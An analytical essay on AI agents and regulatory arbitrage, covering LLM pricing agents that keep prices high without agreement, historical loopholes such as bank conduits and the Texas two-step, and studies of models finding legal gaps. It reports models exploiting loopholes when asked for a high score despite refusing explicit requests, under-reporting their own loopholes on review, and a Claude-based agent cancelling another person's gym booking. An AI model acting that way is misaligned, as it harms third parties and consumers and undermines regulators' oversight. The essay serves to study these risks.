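In one experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each sold a product in a market that ran for 300 rounds. In every round, each copy saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' past prices, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The copies could communicate only through prices. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate and no mention that the competitor was a machine.

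Prices ended well above the competitive level. With a unit cost of 1, sellers who each chose the best price for a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. When they only repeated the aim of long-run profit, prices were higher and profits were close to the monopoly level.

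The models' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices, though only by about 5% of the monopolist's markup.

Those runs date from late 2023 and early 2024. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so a much more capable model still priced well above the competitive level.

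The result does not always hold. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller takes all the demand. Most conventional learning programs in that market compete prices down to near cost. Excluding pairings that involved an algorithm called UCB, 20 of 21 had done so after 10 million rounds. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the ceiling.

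Whether language models kept prices high depended on how the researchers deployed them. Agents that set a price every round, using a full history that included the rival's prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of past results, and only periodically issued a range of prices with a probability for each, moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions will miss part of what determines prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises the related concern that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms differ in their models, instructions and information. Fish and colleagues did find high prices when two GPT-4 agents had different instructions, but real firms differ much more than those agents did.

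The models in these experiments reached high prices by pursuing profit, and no instruction mentioned the law, so the experiments don't show agents looking for a legal gap. This gap is easier to enter than most because an agent can end up in it without searching. An agent that also predicted how its conduct would be classified would have a further reason to stay there and to avoid sending rivals messages that a court could treat as an agreement.

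### What the law covers so far

American enforcement has concentrated on competitors that share pricing software. In November 2025, the Justice Department entered a consent judgment with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. *Collusion By Code* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reports that the judgment stops RealPage from using real-time, granular pricing data. It also reports that Daniel Glad, the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said in a May 2026 speech that criminal charges are possible if competitors use the same tool on the understanding that their private data will help set one another's prices.

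In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a shared platform, knew that their competitors were doing the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports Glad's caution that this was a civil case at an early stage, and that a criminal prosecutor would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* points out that courts have not yet tested the use of criminal law against pricing algorithms.

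Pooling private data therefore falls under an existing rule that judges are still interpreting. According to a review of the cases summarized in PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, courts have been more receptive to claims about pooled confidential data than to claims about public information or a firm's own data. During 2026, a forecaster should have raised its estimate of the probability that pooling would receive an adverse label.

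Two sellers whose separate agents watch only public prices are much safer. They have pooled nothing and agreed to nothing, so a forecaster would put the chance of an adverse label today quite low, though it shouldn't put it at zero. Britain's competition authority has warned that algorithms that react predictably to market events make tacit coordination more likely, as Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports. The Justice Department has also said it will focus on language models as the hub of a pricing arrangement, according to MLex's *US DOJ enforcer says Antitrust Division thinking on AI pricing conspiracies* (2026). If both sellers use the same model, a prosecutor might argue that it served as such a hub.

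The label a legislature would choose after careful thought is harder to guess. Buyers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it, which is a reason to condemn the conduct. But sensible sellers look at their competitors' prices, and could hardly obey an order to ignore them. The legislature might ban some kinds of pricing agent, cap prices in certain markets or leave the law alone. An agent that sincerely tried to predict the result would end up near the middle of the scale, and would still need some other basis for deciding what to do.

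### The case for acting first

Acting where an institution has not yet ruled can be legitimate and useful. Courts rule only on the cases that people bring them, so somebody usually has to do something new before a court can decide whether it is allowed. Lawmakers sometimes rely on this. Pistor and Xu observe that American state legislatures left the duties of company directors largely for courts to define, because a list of forbidden acts would either miss many abuses or restrict honest managers too much.

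Waiting can also do harm. A robot that refused to risk the vase until somebody settled the question would leave the injured patients without their equipment. In pricing, a general ban would also block agents that help buyers. Some of the language models that Bichler and colleagues tested, for example, profited by charging less than slower rivals. Regulators can step in before harm occurs, but *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (Pistor and Xu, 2002) warns that this is expensive and can stop conduct that should have been allowed.

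Legal uncertainty already discourages some useful projects more than it discourages exploitation. Suppose a new service costs $15 million to launch and earns $1 million a month for 24 months. If the law clearly allows it, the service makes a $9 million profit. With a 50% chance of having to repay all its earnings, it loses $3 million on average, and a careful firm won't launch it. A pricing trick with the same earnings and the same risk, but almost no setup cost, still gains nearly $12 million on average.

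The argument for acting first is strongest when the conduct is open, because the institution can then judge it and stop it if necessary. A firm that wants an answer can describe the practice to the regulator, set the profits aside and invite a test case. A label-predicting agent will do this only if it pays. Suppose the agent in the 24-month example could get a binding answer before it started. It would have a 50% chance of earning $24 million and would otherwise earn nothing, so its expected gain would be $12 million. Acting first and repaying everything after an adverse ruling is worth the same, apart from interest. But if the ruling will affect only future conduct, acting first is worth $24 million, so asking beforehand would cost the agent $12 million.

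## Regulatory arbitrage by firms

Companies with good advisers were choosing their conduct by its predicted legal treatment long before AI agents could. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a transaction to get more favourable legal treatment while keeping its economic substance much the same. The usual definition, from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's abstract reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes parties exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats his example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although incorporating in Delaware would give its owners the best control over its managers. The business is the same in either place, and the choice is rational as long as the tax saved exceeds the extra costs.

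Evasion breaks a rule and depends on nobody finding out, as with Volkswagen's emissions software. Arbitrage can happen in full view, because the firm expects the authorities to accept the arrangement once they see it. Arbitrage also differs from ordinary planning, which changes the substance of what the firm does. A company that closes a dirty factory to avoid a pollution charge has stopped polluting, which was the aim of the charge. If it instead transfers the factory to an exempt subsidiary, it has changed only the factory's legal owner. Many real cases are hard to classify, and Pollman notes that one scholar coined "avoision" for conduct that could be either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion.

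Ordinary financial arbitrage tends to eliminate the price differences it exploits. If the same asset sells for $1 in one market and $2 in another, traders buy at $1 and sell at $2 until the prices meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage doesn't close the gap it exploits. Suppose a bank can hold a $100 share, which costs it another $1 in regulatory capital, or a derivative with the same economic effect, which costs 50 cents. The 50-cent advantage comes from the rules, so it lasts until somebody changes them, however many banks switch to the derivative.

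### Bank capital before 2008

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from several countries, agreed on minimum standards for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. According to the Mercatus Center, the committee wanted to stop differences between national rules from leading to regulatory arbitrage. The new rules created other opportunities for it. They required capital of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. But a loan to a shaky company had the same weight as a loan to a solid one, so a bank could take more risk without holding more capital.

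Banks could also move loans off their books while keeping most of the risk. A bank set up a legally separate company, called a conduit, to hold the loans. The conduit paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, to outside investors. The bank guaranteed the conduit, so it would have to repay investors if the conduit could not.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of company loans, which require $80 million of capital if it keeps them on its own books. If the bank moves the loans to a conduit that it guarantees, and the guarantee requires only a tenth as much capital, it frees $72 million, enough to support another $900 million of lending. Because of the guarantee, the bank still loses money if the borrowers default.

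Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that commercial banks used conduits to securitize $1.3 trillion of assets, and that regulatory arbitrage was an important motive. Banks structured their guarantees to the conduits to reduce their capital requirements, and banks with less capital did this more. This is good evidence of calculation, since a lower requirement benefits a bank most when it is short of capital.

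The loophole was that the capital requirement treated much of the risk as gone when it had stayed with the bank, which was a misclassification given the purpose of the rules. Regulators could inspect the guarantees, so the banks weren't relying on secrecy. Bank staff and their advisers predicted how the guarantees would be treated, which was easy because the regulators had published the formula.

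The banks predicted how regulators would classify the conduits better than they predicted the conduits' risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010) report that losses from the conduits fell mostly on the banks rather than on outside investors, and that banks with more exposure had lower stock returns at the start of the crisis. A capital requirement protects a bank as well as its creditors, so a bank that avoids the requirement gives up some of its own protection. An agent that treats every rule as an obstacle can harm its operator in the same way.

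The regulators responded, but slowly. In a working paper for the committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether banks were weakening the effect of the 1988 rules through riskier lending and capital arbitrage. The Cato Institute dates the first proposal for a replacement to June 1999 and the second to January 2001. The committee hoped to finish that year, but received so many comments that it announced another round of consultation in 2002. It adopted the new rules, Basel II, in 2004, and countries were still phasing them in when the crisis began. Basel II also let some banks use their own ratings of borrowers' risk, so those banks could now manipulate the ratings too.

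### The Texas two-step

The second case concerns companies that face tens of thousands of injury claims. Texas law allows a company to split in two and decide which new company gets each asset and debt. In the manoeuvre known as the Texas two-step, one new company takes the business and the other takes the injury claims. The company with the claims then files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court procedure for reorganizing debts.

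Georgia-Pacific, which makes building and paper products, was the first company to try the Texas two-step, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026). In 2017 it put its asbestos liabilities into a new company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy three months later. WFAE's *The asbestos Texas two-step* (2026) reports about 64,000 pending claims. A bankruptcy filing automatically freezes lawsuits against the company that files, and the court extended this protection to Georgia-Pacific, which was not bankrupt. Georgia-Pacific had agreed to pay for the bankruptcy and for any trust that would compensate the claimants, according to Ward and Smith's *The Fourth Circuit’s 2025 Bankruptcy Decisions*.

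Bestwall could choose a court by predicting how it would treat this arrangement. It filed in North Carolina, where appeals go to the Fourth Circuit. Fredrikson's *Motion to Dismiss Bestwall Case Denied* calls the location unsurprising, because it is harder to get a bankruptcy dismissed there than in any other circuit. In most of the examples so far, the agent had to predict the labels of a single institution, but a firm that can choose among several needs only one that will allow its plan.

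Johnson & Johnson's experience shows how much this choice matters. In 2021 it moved claims over its baby powder into a new company, LTL, which filed for bankruptcy two days after it was formed (McDermott's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Bankruptcy Case for Lack of Good Faith*). LTL too filed in the Fourth Circuit, but a judge there ruled that it was the wrong place, and the case moved to New Jersey, in the Third Circuit. After a five-day trial in February 2022, the New Jersey bankruptcy court accepted the filing as a good-faith attempt to resolve the claims (Mondaq's *Third Circuit Dismisses LTL Mass Tort Bankruptcy*).

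The Third Circuit reversed that decision in January 2023. It held that Chapter 11 is only for companies in financial distress, and LTL had a $61.5 billion backstop, according to ABI's *Third Circuit Reverses and Dismisses J&J’s ‘Baby Powder’ Chapter 11 Case* (2023). In a 2024 opinion, the court recalled describing LTL's funding agreement as "an ATM disguised as a contract." Reed Smith's *Impending financial distress is critical fact in good faith finding* notes the irony, which the court acknowledged, that the more support a parent promises its subsidiary, the harder it is to justify the subsidiary's bankruptcy. But without that support, claimants could have attacked the split as a way of putting assets out of their reach. Johnson & Johnson tried again several times and failed.

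Bestwall has done better. In August 2025 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit held that a bankruptcy court can have jurisdiction over a solvent company, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in June 2026. In August 2026 the bankruptcy judge refused to replace Bestwall's management with an independent trustee, citing progress towards a settlement. The dispute is still open. In September, people with claims against CertainTeed, another manufacturer, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether healthy companies can use the two-step (Wittenberg, 2026, *Asbestos Claimants Ask Justices To Take On 'Texas Two-Step'*). In October, 20 states and the District of Columbia urged the justices to hear a challenge (Sullivan, 2026, *State AGs Take Aim At 'Texas Two-Step' In Brief To Justices*).

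In 2017 this conduct was unaddressed, since no company had tried it and no court had ruled on it. Whether the Fourth Circuit is now misclassifying it depends on what bankruptcy is for. If bankruptcy is meant to help companies that can't pay their debts, Georgia-Pacific has found a loophole. The companies say bankruptcy is also a fair way to settle thousands of claims in one place, and the New Jersey bankruptcy court agreed that this could be a valid purpose. While appeals courts disagree about the purpose, the case is best called undecided.

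The most obvious gain so far is time. At 5% interest, a fixed sum paid nine years late is worth only 64% of its original value, and the claimants include people with cancer who may not live to collect. Even Johnson & Johnson's failed first attempt delayed lawsuits for more than a year. The dismissal ended the delay but did not impose a fine, so a company that expected to lose could still have had a reason to file.

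### What limits firms

Gaps in the law are everywhere, so Pollman asks why firms don't use more of them. One reason is that anti-avoidance doctrines let courts look past the form of a transaction. Most of the other limits depend on people, and an AI agent may remove some of those people from the process.

Expert advice is expensive, which deters firms from small schemes. Suppose a firm could use 1,000 different gaps in the rules, each worth $5,000. If a lawyer charges $20,000 to find and check each gap, none is worth pursuing. If an agent can do the same work for $50 per gap, the firm spends $50,000 and gains $5 million. The conduits and the two-step were large enough to justify hiring teams of advisers, so they are weak evidence of how many smaller gaps firms have left alone.

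An AI agent can quickly find a plan for avoiding a law, but it will do less to reduce the drawbacks of carrying the plan out. Pollman describes Gnutella, a music-sharing network that had almost no central operator, which helped it avoid the legal trouble that had ruined its predecessor, Napster. The same design caused stability and performance problems. A firm that moves abroad to escape one law also has to accept the other laws there, and may find it harder to attract investors and staff.

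Lawyers have professional duties and can lose their licences for helping a client commit fraud. Fleischer nevertheless thought that professional and ethical limits on arbitrage might be "almost trivial" in practice, given how common arbitrage is. Jordan Barry, another scholar whom Pollman cites, replied that these limits do push some deals into different forms. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so the limit doesn't apply to the many everyday choices of wording, timing and location that a firm can make without a lawyer's signed opinion. It still applies to schemes that need one. A developer could train an agent to refuse to help with arbitrage, though the firm might then choose another agent.

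Personal liability matters most when a manager isn't sure a scheme is legal, because the risk of prison is a reason to avoid it even if the company would profit on average. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers equivalent penalties for AI agents, such as disabling them or confiscating their assets, and doubts they would work. Developers may not want to build such penalties into a product, people may be unable to disable a very capable agent, and the threat may not affect its choices. The people who run the firm remain liable for some of what it does, but many crimes require knowledge or intent, so a manager who tells an agent to cut costs legally and never reads its plan is harder to convict than one who approved the plan.

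Reputation limits only what the public can see. Pollman's main example is Uber, which avoided the costs of employing its drivers by classifying them as independent contractors. In 2017, after a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. Uber won it back the next year, for a shorter period than normal, after promising changes. The case is limited evidence that reputation restrains arbitrage, because one of the authority's reasons was Greyball, a tool that Uber companies had used elsewhere to evade law enforcement, and many customers had liked the cheap rides that the contractor arrangement made possible. An agent can damage a firm's reputation just as an employee can, so concern for reputation can also restrain an agent whose goal includes it, but it has little effect on large numbers of small schemes that no journalist would write about.

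Employees can object to a scheme or report it, and large schemes involve many employees. If each of 20 people has an independent 5% chance of reporting a plan, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Twenty copies of one model are likely to judge the plan alike, and if they all report it or all stay silent, the chance remains 5%. Kolt raises a related concern, that agents built on the same few models will share legal values and errors. A developer could make reporting much more likely by training the model to do it, which would affect every copy at once. Agents also tend to leave detailed records, which investigators can search if they know there is something to look for.

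Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier's scenario of an AI system given the world's financial data and laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally." Schneier guesses that it would find some schemes that people could never understand. Objections from lawyers, managers, customers and employees would not limit such schemes, because people can object only to what they understand.

### More of the same, or something new

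One reply is that little of this is new, because firms already choose their conduct by predicting how it will be classified. A tax department predicts how the authorities will treat a transaction, then chooses the cheapest version it expects them to accept. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces how economics and technology made this approach, once marginal, central to compliance work. On this view, AI agents will increase the amount of arbitrage more than they change its kind. Both cases above support this, since people planned the conduits and the first two-steps without AI agents.

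The reply is mostly right that the difference is not one of kind, although Schneier's incomprehensible schemes are an exception. But the difference in amount matters because institutions respond slowly. The Basel Committee took 16 years to replace its first capital rules, and American courts have spent nine years on the Bestwall case. Firms already look for another loophole when one closes, as Apple did when it moved a tax arrangement from Ireland to Jersey after Irish officials cracked down. An agent could have the next arrangement ready before the old loophole closed.

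Copying agents makes this worse, because repeated use of a regulatory gap does not make it less profitable. If one agent finds a gap in a tax rule, 10,000 copies can use it for 10,000 clients, and each client saves as much as the first. Heavy use makes the gap easier to notice, but regulators can still be slow to close it. The conduits had reached $1.3 trillion, and when they failed, the new capital rules were still not fully in force.

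Murray also warns that calculating compliance undermines society's ability to manage shared risks. A rule can still work when a few firms look for gaps in it, as long as most follow its evident purpose out of habit, out of caution or because doing anything else costs too much. Cheap agents would remove that cost, and might weaken the habit in firms that see their competitors gaining from the gaps. Liu and colleagues include the Texas two-step among the real loopholes they use to test whether language models can find such gaps unprompted.

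### The case for letting firms plan

Courts have long accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1934 that nobody has a duty to choose the arrangement that pays the Treasury most, and the House of Lords took a similar view in Britain the following year. Hand still ruled against the taxpayer in the 1934 case. She had created a company for a few days so that shares held by another company she owned could pass to her at a lower rate of tax. Hand held that this was not the kind of corporate reorganization that the statute meant. *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?* (Borek, Frattarelli and Hart, 2014) describes several tests that courts have since used to separate deals with a real business purpose from those done largely to reduce tax.

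A favourable label can also look like a mistake when it isn't one. *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) discusses financial instruments that count as debt for tax purposes but as equity under bank capital rules. Cauble concludes that such inconsistency is not necessarily a problem, since different regimes may have good reasons to classify a transaction differently. For example, tax officials may want to know whether a payment resembles interest, while bank regulators may want to know whether the instrument can absorb losses.

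Some arbitrage also draws attention to bad rules. Partnoy points out that firms wouldn't spend money to avoid a regulation unless complying with it cost them more. This tells lawmakers that a rule is expensive, but not that it is bad. The capital rules cost banks money because they made banks hold capital, as intended. The information would also be less useful if agents could find loopholes cheaply. When a firm spends $10 million on advisers to escape a rule, lawmakers can infer that the rule costs it at least that much, but they can infer almost nothing when an agent finds a way round for $50.

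Partnoy thinks scholars should stop calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" and should ask, among other things, whether the people behind a transaction reasonably believe it ought to receive the favourable treatment. A manager can answer that question, truthfully or not, but a label-predicting agent only estimates what treatment the transaction will receive. A court could therefore apply the test only to the people who deployed the agent, and they may never have considered the transaction.

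## What happens when language models search rule systems

The bankers and lawyers in the previous cases deliberately looked for loopholes, but a language model may look for them without being told to. Liu and colleagues trained models to score well in simulated institutions, did not mention loopholes in the instructions, and then checked whether the models' plans exploited gaps that real authorities had later closed.

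### Training against a growing list of rules

The test set, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated environments. Thirty-two are historical, each built from a real regulation whose loopholes became public and led to amendments or proposals for reform. The researchers removed these fixes from the rules and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are synthetic. GPT-5.1 wrote them around planted loopholes of ten familiar types, and people checked the results. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, set in worlds such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

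The model receives the regulation, its own role and task, the scoring rules and a list of patches, which are rules that close particular loopholes. It doesn't receive the answer key, the list of actions the simulator recognizes or the rules that determine their consequences. It writes a plan in ordinary prose. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then works out which actions the plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn.

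In each round the model writes six plans, and each plan that breaks no patch earns:

reward = eligibility + rank

Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. Rank compares the plan's points with those of the other valid plans in the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that breaks a current patch gets zero in total, however many points it would have scored. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch against it and adds the patch to the list the model sees in the next round. A standard run lasts ten rounds, or 60 plans.

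This is close to the filtering agent described earlier, though the scoring rules also let the model weigh penalties against gains. In a social media environment, for example, a plan earns points for views and loses 100 if the platform suspends the account. The model's forecast is easier than most agents' would be, because it can see the patches and only has to judge how the checker will apply them. The checker also examines every plan, so the model can't gain by keeping a plan from being inspected.

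### What training added

Liu and colleagues measured recall (the share of fixes in the answer key that matched at least one of the model's strategies) and precision (the share of strategies that matched a fix). They compared training with three search methods that used the same number of plans but left the model unchanged.

| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
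|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompt repeatedly, showing new patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combine and mutate the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The trained model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did best on the historical environments, but its recall was only 7.5 percentage points higher than the simplest method's. The untrained model could therefore already produce most of these strategies when asked for a high score. Its pretraining data probably described many of them, since the researchers built the environments from news reports, forums and policy documents.

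Memory is less useful in the fictional environments, where the trained model did worse than the same model writing all its plans at once. Liu and colleagues explain that each of these environments is built around one planted loophole, which leaves little for further rounds to find. They also report that a model trained on the historical environments did better on the other two sets than models trained on those sets directly, by more than 15 points at its best checkpoint. This suggests that training taught a general skill, although choosing the best checkpoint makes the advantage look larger.

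Four other openly available models, trained in the same way, recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical fixes, so the ability is not limited to one model. These figures don't show how much of the ability came from the training.

### Penalties, refusals and patches

Larger penalties did more to delay the first loophole than to prevent loopholes. The researchers multiplied every penalty in the historical environments by factors from 0 to 20, and recall stayed largely flat. This is what we would expect from the earlier argument about cleared conduct, since a plan that keeps the account from being suspended loses nothing at any multiple. However, the reward depends on how a plan ranks and whether it beats the previous best, so a penalty twenty times larger has little effect unless it changes the order of the plans. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about heavy fines in the real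 world than the range of multipliers suggests.

Changing the training procedure didn't stop the search either. Across three environments, average recall was 0.70 without any defence and 0.57 with the most effective change, which made the model's plans less varied.

The earlier ring test and the study of refusals did not show whether a model that refuses an explicit request for a loophole would still use one to reach a goal. Liu and colleagues tested both requests on the same model. When they told it to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked for a high score under the same rules, it almost never refused and produced loophole strategies. It also refused far more often in the synthetic environments than in the fictional ones, although the planted loopholes were the same, so its refusals depended heavily on whether the wording resembled a real institution.

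When asked to review its own work, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It reliably flagged plans that contained explicit legal or ethical language, but tended to miss those that relied on unclear procedures or on interactions between institutions.

In five environments the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes, reaching 65 for airline tickets, 64 for drug patents, 46 for government procurement, 32 for credit cards and 12 for the salary cap in professional basketball. The patches did have an effect, since scores peaked early in most environments and no plan passed the checker in the last round in four of the five. Liu and colleagues found that many patches forbade the visible way of scoring points but left the underlying weakness in place. Later plans could therefore use the same mechanism while being worded as compliant,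 as can happen when a law bans one named transaction.

### The drug-patent case

One example is the Hatch-Waxman Act, the American law on when cheaper copies of a drug can enter the market. Under the original rules, a drug company could obtain several successive 30-month delays to a competitor's approval. The first patch in the model's run closed this loophole, as Congress had done in 2003. The next patches limited settlements in which a drug company pays a competitor to stay out of the market, a practice that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches addressed companies that extend their protection with slightly changed versions of a drug. Bills before Congress would restrict some of these practices, but none had become law by the time of the study.

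The run followed the order of the real reforms and then went beyond them. Liu and colleagues call this a tendency rather than a guarantee, since the model was optimizing for points and nothing in that goal required it to follow history. One explanation is that the most profitable loopholes are the ones that such a model finds and lawmakers notice. Another is that the reforms were in both models' training data. Gemini wrote the patches, so some of the resemblance to real legislation may come from its training data rather than from the plans. The later bills were also public proposals, so matching one doesn't show that the model discovered something new.

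### How far to trust the simulation

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the institutions, wrote the patches and judged whether a strategy matched a known fix. The researchers checked parts of this work by hand. Two annotators labeled 100 pairs of strategies and fixes. They agreed on 83 pairs, and a third annotator settled the rest. Gemini's judgment matched the final human label on 93 of the 100 pairs. In a separate check on 64 plans, annotators accepted Gemini's reading of the plan's actions in about 90% of their judgments.

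These checks support the claim that the strategies targeted the same weaknesses as the real fixes, but they don't establish that a strategy would have worked. A broad plan can also match many fixes at once, and one airline plan matched nine of the ten in its answer key. Liu and colleagues didn't train any closed frontier models or submit anything to a real institution, and they present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage.

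### Predicting whether a tax scheme will pass

A model that invents schemes is useful to a label-predicting agent only if the agent can tell which ones the authorities will accept. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested both abilities on 36 known American tax strategies, most of them from a public list of transactions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had singled out. A tax expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each strategy.

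Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models whether each tax strategy was "correct", meaning that the law really produced the claimed result, and whether it was "viable", meaning that it had enough legal basis to give a taxpayer who disclosed it a chance of avoiding penalties. They note that many viable strategies would fail in court, and that taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit. An agent that cares only about penalties would therefore ask whether a strategy is viable.

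Without seeing an expert's analysis, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 34 or 35 of the 36 strategies viable and between 22 and 31 correct. The researchers then replaced one step in each strategy so that it could not work. An expert would have called none of these altered versions viable, but o3 called 12 viable, Gemini 14 and Claude 20. All three models judged every altered version incorrect, but the researchers had rewritten the altered steps until the models did so.

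The researchers also gave two older models the facts, the goals and the relevant legal texts, and asked for a complete strategy. The expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36 fully worked. One of o1-preview's strategies has not been tested in court but appears to be new, since the researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found nothing that suggested it.

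Suppose an agent writes 36 strategies, of which 11 work, and keeps those it considers viable. If it were as accurate as o3 was on the known and altered strategies, it would keep roughly 10.7 of the 11 that work and 8.3 of the 25 that don't, so roughly 44% of the strategies it kept would fail. An agent that acted on these forecasts would often get into trouble, unless the authorities failed to look.

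The sample is small, and grading it required legal judgments that other experts could dispute. The researchers had also picked out the relevant passages of law for the models, which made the search much easier than starting from the whole tax code. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Finding a flaw in a statute

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested something closer to a search through raw legislation. They define a legal zero-day as a previously unknown flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as someone discovers it, without needing a court case, and takes weeks or months to fix. Their main example comes from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that several politicians might be dual citizens under other countries'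 laws. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

A legal zero-day may profit nobody, so it is not always a loophole. But finding either can require tracing how a few words in one clause change the duties in another. To test this skill, lawyers broke an important part of real legislation by making small, plausible changes to the text. In one puzzle, the new definitions sounded ordinary, but the law no longer covered conduct that should have been illegal. Each model received the original and altered texts and had to find the serious flaw and explain why it mattered.

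The six models, all from mid-2025, did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 10%, followed by o3 at 6.7%, and o4-mini scored lowest at 1.9%. Every model's margin of error includes zero, so the ranking is unreliable. An AI judge, o3, graded the answers. It agreed with human experts on all 25 answers in a validation set, but it was also one of the models tested.

These scores are hard to compare with SocioHack's 61% because the tasks were very different. In SocioHack, a model had 60 attempts, could find any of several weaknesses, and might have read about them beforehand. Here, each puzzle had one accepted answer, which a lawyer had recently planted. Sadler and Sherburn point out that real legal systems may contain a very large number of flaws. An agent that needs only one can use a search that usually fails, provided it can recognize the occasional success. The puzzles were easier than real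 law in one respect, because lawyers had cut the legislation down to the relevant parts.

### Wearing down an opponent in court

A legal procedure can be open to abuse even when every step is allowed. In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) simulated lawsuits in which each side could take 13 kinds of action, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. A program applied the procedural rules, and a simulated judge granted motions and imposed sanctions with set probabilities. In one sequence, a party alternated repeated, moderate document requests with settlement offers. The opponent's costs rose, but no single request was large enough to bring a sanction.

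Badhe compared four ways of choosing actions: a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning; GPT-4o; a simple learning program that picked a tactic, such as delay, for GPT-4o to carry out; and fixed rules written by hand. An "exploit score" mainly measured the cost and burden a party imposed on its opponent relative to what it bore itself.

| Player | Win rate | Exploit score, lenient judge | Exploit score, strict judge | Tournament rating |
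|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 74.2% | 1.01 | 1.12 | −97.6 |
| Learned tactic with GPT-4o | 57.1% | 1.18 | 0.90 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.3% | 10.92 | 10.38 | 95.9 |
| Fixed rules | 25.4% | 23.24 | 25.09 | −97.9 |

The player with the highest exploit score learned nothing and won least often, so the score seems to measure aggressive filing more than finding loopholes that succeed. The trained network had the best win rate but one of the worst ratings when all the players faced one another. It had trained only against the fixed rules, so it may have learned to beat one weak opponent.

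The reward also limits what the experiment can show. The trained network gained 0.20 for each unit of burden it added to its opponent and lost only 0.01 for each unit of its own, so it is unsurprising that it learned to burden its opponent.

The aggregate figures don't support Badhe's claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploit scores. The average score was 24.6 when the judge's tendency to impose sanctions was 0.10 and 25.7 when it was 0.90, with wide and overlapping margins. Badhe did not compare the simulation with real court records, and the simulated judge never adapts to a repeated tactic, as a human judge might.

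### Agents on live websites

In 2026, the technology news site TechSpot reported an incident in Australia that was not part of an experiment. A man named Andrew asked an AI agent to book a place in a popular gym class. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude model through a platform called OpenClaw, found a way to reserve places weeks before booking opened. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, explaining that it had been testing whether the system would allow this. Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

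The booking software accepted the request because it didn't check who was making it. That was a technical failure, not a decision by the gym to let customers cancel each other's places. An agent that predicted the gym's reaction should have expected an objection. It might have expected nobody to notice, but it told Andrew at once what it had done, which would be odd if it were relying on secrecy. A simpler reading is that it treated whatever the software accepted as available. Andrew's request to move to the top also encouraged this, since he could only move up if people ahead of him lost their places.

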